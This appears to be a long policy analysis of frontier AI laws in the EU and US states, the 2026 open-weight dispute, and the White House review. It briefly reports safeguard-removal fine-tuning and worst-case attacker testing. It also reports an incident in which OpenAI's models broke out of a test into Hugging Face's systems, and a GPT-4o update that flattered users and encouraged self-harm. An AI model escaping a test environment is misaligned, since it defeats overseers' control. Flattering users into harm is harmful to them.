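A $2 million testing programme equals about 14% of the computing cost of the smallest training run covered by the EU's rules. Under California's SB 1047, the share would have been 2%. The state-of-the-art clause could raise the EU share without any change in the law. Fines may also weigh more on small developers, because the maximum is €15 million or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €100 million, €15 million is 15% of turnover. But Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so the tests alone would hardly threaten it.

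The rules cover many of the leading firms' important rivals. Llama 3.1 405B was above the threshold, and so are newer models from any developer that spends a few tens of millions of dollars on computing. But the model underlying DeepSeek's R1 used about a third of the threshold amount, so at least one strong competitor fell outside the presumption. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities high enough.

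The leading firms asked for simpler rules, and the independent drafters wanted fewer companies covered. This is evidence against a scheme by the leaders to burden their rivals. Their influence over the standard comes mainly from their technical lead, and it would persist even if they stopped lobbying.

It is too early to measure the effect on competition. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Evidence of an effect would include smaller developers keeping their training runs just below 10^25 operations, delaying releases in Europe, or failing to find evaluators because the leading firms had already booked them.

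## State testing and audit laws of 2025 and 2026

US states require less of AI developers than the EU does, but their requirements have grown each year. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose how they assess severe risks. A 2026 Illinois law will also require them to hire auditors to check whether they follow the practices they disclosed. The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a stricter rule that would have outsiders test the models several times a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law but disagree about the Massachusetts proposal.

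### Disclosure in California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it assesses them, and how it uses outside testers. It must follow that framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state quarterly summaries of its internal assessments, even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality.

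SB 53 lets a developer choose its own tests but requires it to run them as it said it would. A developer that crosses the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Legislators cut it from $10 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue and about half the cost of a thorough testing programme. A company that broke its promises would probably fear bad publicity more than the fine. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a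 detailed framework gives the attorney general more to check.

New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The legislature had also approved an audit requirement, but the bill lost it during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. The final act requires developers to describe how they use outside testers but doesn't require them to use any, as *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective* points out. The act closely follows SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

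Universities also campaigned against the New York bill. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached more than two million people.

### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

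He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. Clark had written that he was optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it, and had compared advanced models to mysterious creatures rather than predictable machines. Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

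Amodei's reply answers the claim about start-ups well. A young company that builds products on Claude has no duties under SB 53, and one that trains its own frontier model has only light duties. But the reply doesn't address rivals of Anthropic's size, and a company that sells models to start-ups has no commercial reason to want more competitors training their own models.

Sacks's claim about responsibility is weaker. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it only days before the final vote. The committee listed no other frontier developer among the supporters, so Anthropic's backing may well have helped the bill without causing it. Sacks himself favoured little regulation and had made his career investing in technology companies.

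### Outside audits in Illinois

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires disclosures like California's and adds an annual outside audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that it applies to frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million and that private citizens can't sue under it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

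Some duties under the Illinois law begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The article describes the three states' similar laws as a de facto national standard.

The auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. If the company promises a weak test in its framework and runs that test, it passes. The audit therefore makes false claims riskier but does not require more thorough testing.

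OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took this as a sign that they didn't expect it to be burdensome. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. The argument has some merit, but the law gives everyone until 2028 to develop both.

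Andreessen Horowitz finances both the American Innovators Network, which opposed SB 315, and the Leading the Future fund, whose arm Build American AI announced its support for the bill after it had passed. The fund had done much the same with the softened RAISE Act.

### What Massachusetts is considering

The Massachusetts Senate passed AI rules on 24 July 2026 as part of a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The main provisions are in an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which would require an annual audit like the one in Illinois and, separately, an independent evaluation of the developer's models for each type of catastrophic risk.

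The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted copies of its risk reports. It would assess the danger independently, including how well the models can automate AI research, and note where it disagreed with the developer. It would then publish its findings, with only the redactions the bill allows. The developer could pay the evaluator at market rates but couldn't make payment depend on the result. Ryan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development.

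Accounts of the proposal differ on whether evaluations are due every four months or every six, because legislators wrote two texts. The Senate's text requires an evaluation at least every 120 days, while a House proposal, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, set the limit at 180 days. The Senate's text also sets a 180-day deadline, but for updating the developer's own risk report. Under the Senate's text, a company would therefore need at least three evaluations a year even if it published only two reports.

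The House amendment also set different thresholds from California's. It covered a company with more than $500 million in revenue from AI, or one that had spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which has only the lighter duties under California's revenue test. Senate No. 3224 leaves thresholds and penalties to the bill it amends.

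| Measure | Outside check | Who has the full duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
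| Massachusetts Senate text | Annual audit, plus evaluation every 120 days | Set elsewhere in the bill | Set elsewhere in the bill | In negotiation with the House |
| Massachusetts House amendment | Annual audit, plus evaluation every 180 days | Over 10^26 operations, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | $1 million per violation | Left out of the bill the House passed |

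The Massachusetts rules may never become law. The House passed its version of the package 148 to 2 without any frontier AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from both chambers received the package on 30 July and had still not agreed on it by 3 December. If they don't agree by 5 January 2027, the package lapses. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, is one of the six negotiators. Governor Maura Healey left such rules out of her original proposal.

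The Senate's timetable would be tight. Evaluations would start in January 2027, or 180 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, but the attorney general would have a year to publish standards for evaluators. If six developers each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation took five people three months, the work would occupy about 22 evaluators full time, which is a lot for a field with only a handful of small organisations. The attorney general would, however, be asked to help new evaluators with funding.

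Two trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), raised the shortage of auditors in a letter of 1 July, before the Senate voted. They urged Massachusetts to study first whether qualified auditors existed, as Virginia had chosen to do. The letter addressed an earlier version of the bill that required only annual audits. It also warned of the burden on small businesses and start-ups, but this warning is unconvincing because the audit duty it describes applied only to large frontier developers.

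### Why Anthropic and its rivals disagree

Ryan reports that Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In August, OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Finegold asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

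OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. The company also argues that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against attacks. The Massachusetts text lets a developer release a model without waiting for an evaluation, which weakens that argument, but reviews could still slow a release if they took up the time of the engineers preparing it.

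The fees can't explain much of the opposition. By the earlier estimates, one outside evaluation costs about $525,000, including secure access, and a risk report costs $600,000. Three evaluations, two reports and a $375,000 audit would cost about $3.2 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.007% for one the size of Anthropic, whose annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Evaluating every six months instead of every four would save only about $525,000 a year.

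OpenAI and Google probably care more about what the evaluators would see and publish. Outsiders would examine their most capable models, possibly including unreleased ones, and could publicly contradict the companies' own assessments. Plaintiffs could quote the evaluators' reports in court. These are good reasons for a company to oppose the bill, whatever its effect on competition.

OpenAI and Google oppose the bill, as the fixed-cost model predicts for a rule that every large company can afford. If the evaluations protected all the leading developers, most of them should support it.

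A narrower accusation is that the bill would favour Anthropic over the other leaders. Some evidence supports this. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to publish "risk reports" every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The Massachusetts texts use the same term for a similar document on a similar schedule, so Anthropic would have less to change than its rivals.

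It is harder to see how Anthropic would profit. In the two-firm market with fixed costs of 400, a company that already pays 150 for a test earns 161 whether or not its rival has to pay too. Requiring the rival to pay cuts its profit from 311 to 161, but it stays in business and charges the same price. Anthropic would gain only if the evaluations delayed its rivals or embarrassed them in front of customers. The reports could embarrass rivals by letting buyers compare companies on safety. But a bad report could hurt Anthropic too, and the public should arguably want companies to compete on safety.

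The critics' best circumstantial evidence is the change in Anthropic's position. In 2024 it asked California to drop prescriptive testing rules. In 2025 it backed disclosure, and in 2026 it backed repeated outside evaluation. Over the same period it grew from a challenger into a company valued at $900 billion, more than OpenAI, according to Transformer. A company's interest in protecting its lead should grow as the lead does. But the models also became much more dangerous in those years, which would also lead a company sincerely worried about safety to ask for stricter rules.

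### Political spending

Both camps are also spending on elections, and the opponents of strict state rules have more money. Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. Meta set aside another $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

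OpenAI supports some state bills, but its president is helping to fund Leading the Future's campaign against the state route. OpenAI's top strategist calls that route "reverse federalism" (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). The two positions are compatible if OpenAI mainly wants a single standard and sees matching state laws as one way to get it. Most of the campaign's money comes from companies and investors who want fewer state rules. This spending would make little sense if the large developers expected these rules to protect them.

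### Looking for harm to small developers

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and no small developer appears to have publicly blamed it for a delayed or abandoned model. One early allegation of a violation was against OpenAI, a leading developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied the allegation.

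The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the law is harmless, because few companies could have reason to complain yet. According to JD Supra, few have disclosed training a model above the threshold. The same article cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most developers of those models would have only the lighter duties unless their revenue passed $500 million.

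Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff", in which companies stay just below 10^26 operations or restructure to keep their revenue under $500 million. The incentive to do so is small. Having one employee spend three months on the lighter duties, at a cost of $75,000, would add less than 0.1% to the cost of a $114 million training run. Turning away customers to stay under the revenue threshold would cost far more than writing a safety framework. Restructuring wouldn't help much, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

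a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, argues that state AI bills raise compliance costs even for small developers with no ties to the states concerned. That may be true of other AI bills. It's a poor description of the frontier laws, which exempt almost every small developer. A start-up with a lawyer in each state might still pay to confirm that it is exempt, and nobody seems to have measured that cost.

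California could also change which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) lists this among the decisions the state faces as it implements the law. The people best qualified to advise on such decisions move between governments and the companies those governments oversee. Of those who worked on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

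### The four tests

Relative to revenue, even the Massachusetts evaluations would cost the smallest company with the full duties nearly 100 times as much as they would cost Anthropic. But a company with $500 million in annual revenue is unlikely to close because it has to spend 0.6% of that on evaluations. A queue for evaluators would be a more serious problem for a newcomer, which would have only 180 days to find an evaluator.

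The laws cover the leaders' largest American rivals, including xAI, whose affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold. They do not cover developers that train models with less than 10^26 operations, wherever they are based, so customers can still switch to a cheaper model from a company with no duties under these laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three enacted laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

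There is no sign yet that any of the laws has affected competition, though only California's has taken effect.

Massachusetts gives the critics their strongest evidence from company positions since Altman's 2023 testimony. Anthropic is backing the most demanding provision of a bill that could pass within weeks, and it is better prepared for that provision than its rivals are. But Anthropic would have to admit the same evaluators on the same terms as its rivals. Its two main competitors can easily afford to comply, and it is hard to name a company that the rule would force out of the market.

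## Open-weight models and the disputes of 2026

The state laws set their thresholds by computing power and revenue, and the same thresholds apply whether a developer keeps its model private or lets anyone download it. Identical rules can still be much harder on open-weight developers. In July 2026, AI companies argued publicly about open-weight models after a Chinese open-weight model came close to the performance of the best American models.

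### What a developer gives up

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, it can no longer undo a mistake by withdrawing the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published that August, because people already had their own copies. Downloads later exceeded three million a month.

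Developers of closed models also watch how customers use them, block dangerous requests and ban people who keep making them. Anyone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can switch off such filters without the developer finding out. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests helps only partly. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have repeatedly defeated safeguards designed to survive tampering, and that doing so may cost an attacker only tens of dollars.

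A developer therefore has to judge, before release, what others could modify its model to do, and the answer depends on who they are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should describe the attacker before testing, including their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, money and time. A test that imitates a lone amateur reveals little about what a government laboratory could do with the same model.

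### How OpenAI tested for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, but those refusal rates don't show how a model will behave after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure computing budget who could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

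The biology copy improved substantially on many tests but still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of the company's main biology tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking copy improved only slightly, and neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the company's threshold for "High" risk, and its internal safety group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was too.

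OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models more dangerous. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. During the tests, Chinese developers published two more models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss, so OpenAI decided that its release would add little to the danger.

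That conclusion depended partly on what OpenAI's rivals had already published. Under this approach, the first model released at a new level of ability is the hardest to justify, and each release makes the next one easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level even though no single step looked large. They recommend considering a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

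The results only estimate the worst case. The team had limited training data and gave the models fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better. But it compared its modified copies of gpt-oss with unmodified Chinese models, which probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported tests of this kind.

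OpenAI has not published what the exercise cost. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. Spending $1 million to imitate the attacker would add 24% to that. The same test would add 0.7% to the $139 million cost of a model trained with 10^26 operations. OpenAI also used its own training software, which it describes as the best in the field, and a small laboratory would have nothing comparable.

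### Costly duties and impossible ones

Developers of closed models also have reasons to run worst-case tests. Someone might steal the model, and the EU's code of practice already expects tests that match a likely attacker's abilities. This narrows the gap in testing costs between open and closed releases. The larger differences between them concern what happens after release.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
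|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Cheap | Cheap |
| Give outsiders access after release | Requires secure systems | Almost free, since anyone can download the model |
| Test what a well-funded attacker could make of it | Costly | Costly, and more important |
| Test every possible modification | Impossible | Impossible |
| Monitor users for misuse | Costly | Impossible for copies that others run |
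| Correct or withdraw the model | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Mandatory worst-case testing makes an open release more expensive, but a law that requires developers to be able to withdraw their models forbids open release altogether, even if it never mentions weights. The final version of California's SB 1047 avoided this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled.

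The standard of proof can also make a costly duty impossible to meet. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still sell access to the model and rely on its safeguards and monitoring. An open-weight developer with the same inconclusive result could not rely on those protections, so a law requiring proof of safety would stop its release.

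Developers have some ways to narrow the gap. They can first offer a model through their own servers, watch for misuse, and publish the weights later. This delays the release but lets them find problems while they can still fix them. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect. Filtering may also work poorly for hacking, because defending networks takes much the same knowledge as attacking them.

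### A real danger or an unwelcome competitor?

The heavier burden on open releases may reflect a greater risk. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. If publishing the weights creates a danger that selling access does not, a good safety rule should cost open-weight developers more, and the higher cost does not by itself show that closed developers wrote the rule.

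Critics of such rules see them as a way to get rid of the cheapest competitors. A company that downloads an open-weight model pays only for the computers to run it, so developers of closed models can't charge much more unless their models are clearly better. Open-weight developers are in much the same position as the small rivals in Salop and Scheffman's model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that wide use of open models could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to go public. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to the worry that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. It argues that customers who switch have decided the frontier model isn't worth its price, which is ordinary competition.

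Both accounts can be true, because the same restriction can prevent attacks and raise a closed developer's profits. Whether the public should accept the higher prices depends on how much danger the open models add, which is hard to establish.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need better models than attackers, and need them first, to repair weaknesses in time. Publishing a model gives both sides the same tool on the same day. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more sceptical about the biological risk. The median bioterrorist attack outside warfare has killed nobody, and AI would presumably make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. The first deaths would then prompt governments to act. That argument offers little reassurance about open weights, because a government could not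 recall a published model after an attack.

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides evidence. OpenAI's closed models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Keeping the weights private had not prevented this. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack records, commercial closed models blocked its requests on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), points out that Hugging Face had less capable tools than its attacker because OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for the test. The firm still considers the case for controls sound in principle, particularly once models consistently outperform human experts at hacking.

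### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute began after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July. The model performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Fortune (2026), American companies such as the coding start-up Cursor were already turning to Chinese open models to save money, and the White House had reportedly considered restricting their use.

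Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning about powerful open-weight models in Washington. The headline fits Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had pointed out that published weights are difficult to recall or update. OpenAI warned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another company's model. Its spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, which the company did not spell out. Critics including David Sacks, who in 2025 had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, said that closer scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

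On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, create competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they thought defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and more people would find and repair weaknesses in a model they could inspect. They asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions", to fund computing for start-ups and researchers, and to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully.

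The letter takes no position on mandatory testing before release. It favours evaluation in general and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude the main purpose of dangerous-capability testing, which is to find a danger before it harms anyone.

The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Several of them had opposed SB 1047. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of these signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though Microsoft had a large investment in OpenAI. Nvidia gains from almost any new model, open or closed, because developers and users need chips.

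Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend. PPC Land reported 77 signatories by 27 July. By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's web edition of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

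OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, but their signatures are only weak evidence against the theory that closed developers want to suppress open ones. Signing committed them to very little, since a company could sign the letter and still ask Congress to require tests of every powerful model. Both companies also signed only after their absence had attracted attention.

### Anthropic's statement

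Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said that had never been his goal.

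His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. His second was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would behave dangerously. He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

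The tests would check models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wanted to use tests to find out whether an open model is more dangerous than a closed one, rather than assume the answer. He also thought testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

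He accepted much of the letter, including its claims about access, competition and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

### Whether the conditions amount to a ban

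Critics replied that Anthropic wanted to ban open models by other means. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), drafted in late July and published in September, says the company was advocating "what amounts to a ban". Techdirt (2026) argued that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking the government to forbid the conditions that make good open models possible. It objected in particular to a crackdown on distillation, which it said would add nothing to safety and only hurt cheaper competitors, because a safety test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it. It also warned that mandatory testing could become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford, and so "create its own moat".

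Techdirt is right that the crackdown on distillation would hurt Anthropic's cheaper rivals. Distillation lets them build good models with fewer chips, so restricting it would raise their costs but not Anthropic's. But in its argument about safety, Techdirt overlooks the reason Amodei gave. He wanted to slow China's government, which could use a distilled model whether or not anyone had tested it. People may doubt that reason, especially since Anthropic would profit, but safety tests would not slow China's government.

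The charge is weaker against the testing proposal, because most open models would be exempt. For the most capable ones, whether the charge holds depends on what happens when a model fails the tests, which Amodei's statement does not specify. If the developer of a dangerous model could not publish it but could sell access behind safeguards, open models would stop improving at the level where models fail the tests, while closed models would continue to improve.

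Zhang cites estimates that open models are six months to a year behind closed ones. If closed models reached the danger level in January 2027, open models would reach it by January 2028 and stop there. By January 2030, the best open model would be three years behind. Closed developers would then face no competition from free models for the most demanding work, although many customers would still find the older open models good enough. The letter's signatories recommend frontier models only for "genuine frontier problems".

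The gap would be smaller if developers learned to remove dangerous knowledge without weakening the rest of the model. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable parts, which might make this possible. Regulators could also raise the threshold for what counts as dangerous as defences improve.

Mishcon de Reya similarly thinks that large laboratories could absorb the cost of the proposal's testing more easily than small open-source teams, and that exempting less capable models is the right way to deal with this. But it doesn't think AI laboratories should set the threshold for exemption on their own. The threshold could be low enough that testing covers many of Anthropic's competitors, or high enough that it covers only a few large companies.

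### The voluntary review and the June withdrawal

While companies argued about mandatory tests, the White House was setting up a voluntary review. A draft executive order from May 2026 would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. After objections from the industry and Sacks, on 2 June President Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days, according to another article in PPC Land. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing because he worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

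The order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*). The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*), but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Because the tests are classified, developers may struggle to predict whether their models will be covered.

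The government soon used powers outside the voluntary scheme to restrict Anthropic's models. In June the White House pointed out a security vulnerability, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. The government then used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to take both offline for nearly three weeks.

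According to Axios, no laboratory had pushed harder for regulation than Anthropic. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics blamed the company's own warnings for the government's alarm. A Financial Times count found that about five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate. The count does not show whether officials acted because of those statements.

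The withdrawal could easily have cost far more than any testing programme. If the two models accounted for a tenth of Anthropic's $47 billion in annualised revenue, three weeks offline would have cost about $270 million in sales, or 135 times as much as a $2 million testing programme. Customers who switched to Anthropic's older models would have reduced the loss.

Open-weight competitors could keep releasing models. Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the ban, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 a few days later. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes these models as comparable to Anthropic's and argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place. Officials could shut down the closed models because Anthropic still controlled them.

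### The August framework

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs its contents from the accounts of people familiar with the process.

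The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present risks to national security, but one of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment while the developer's own employees have limited access to it. That could be a real problem for a company whose engineers use unreleased models in their daily work.

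The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. This is odd for a security policy, because the models that most worried officials in Washington included open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Some people expect the omission to help open-weight developers, who can release a model without waiting a month or handing it to the government. A company trying to catch up with the leaders would benefit most, since every month of delay makes its model less competitive.

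Others expect customers to prefer "government-approved" closed models. A bank or a defence contractor might choose a reviewed model to protect itself from blame, even if an open one were equally safe. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit their models, so they may be unable to get the same approval.

Websites' preference for Google after the GDPR partly supports this fear. But the GDPR made websites liable, whereas the White House framework puts no duty on customers. The framework's secrecy also makes approval less useful for marketing, unless companies announce that their models have passed. Start-ups that choose Chinese models to save money probably care more about price than about approval. The omission therefore seems more likely to hurt open developers in government and regulated industries than elsewhere.

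The companies at the meeting gained a more certain advantage because they heard how officials understood the rules and could ask questions, while a small laboratory had to rely on press reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public.

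### The four tests

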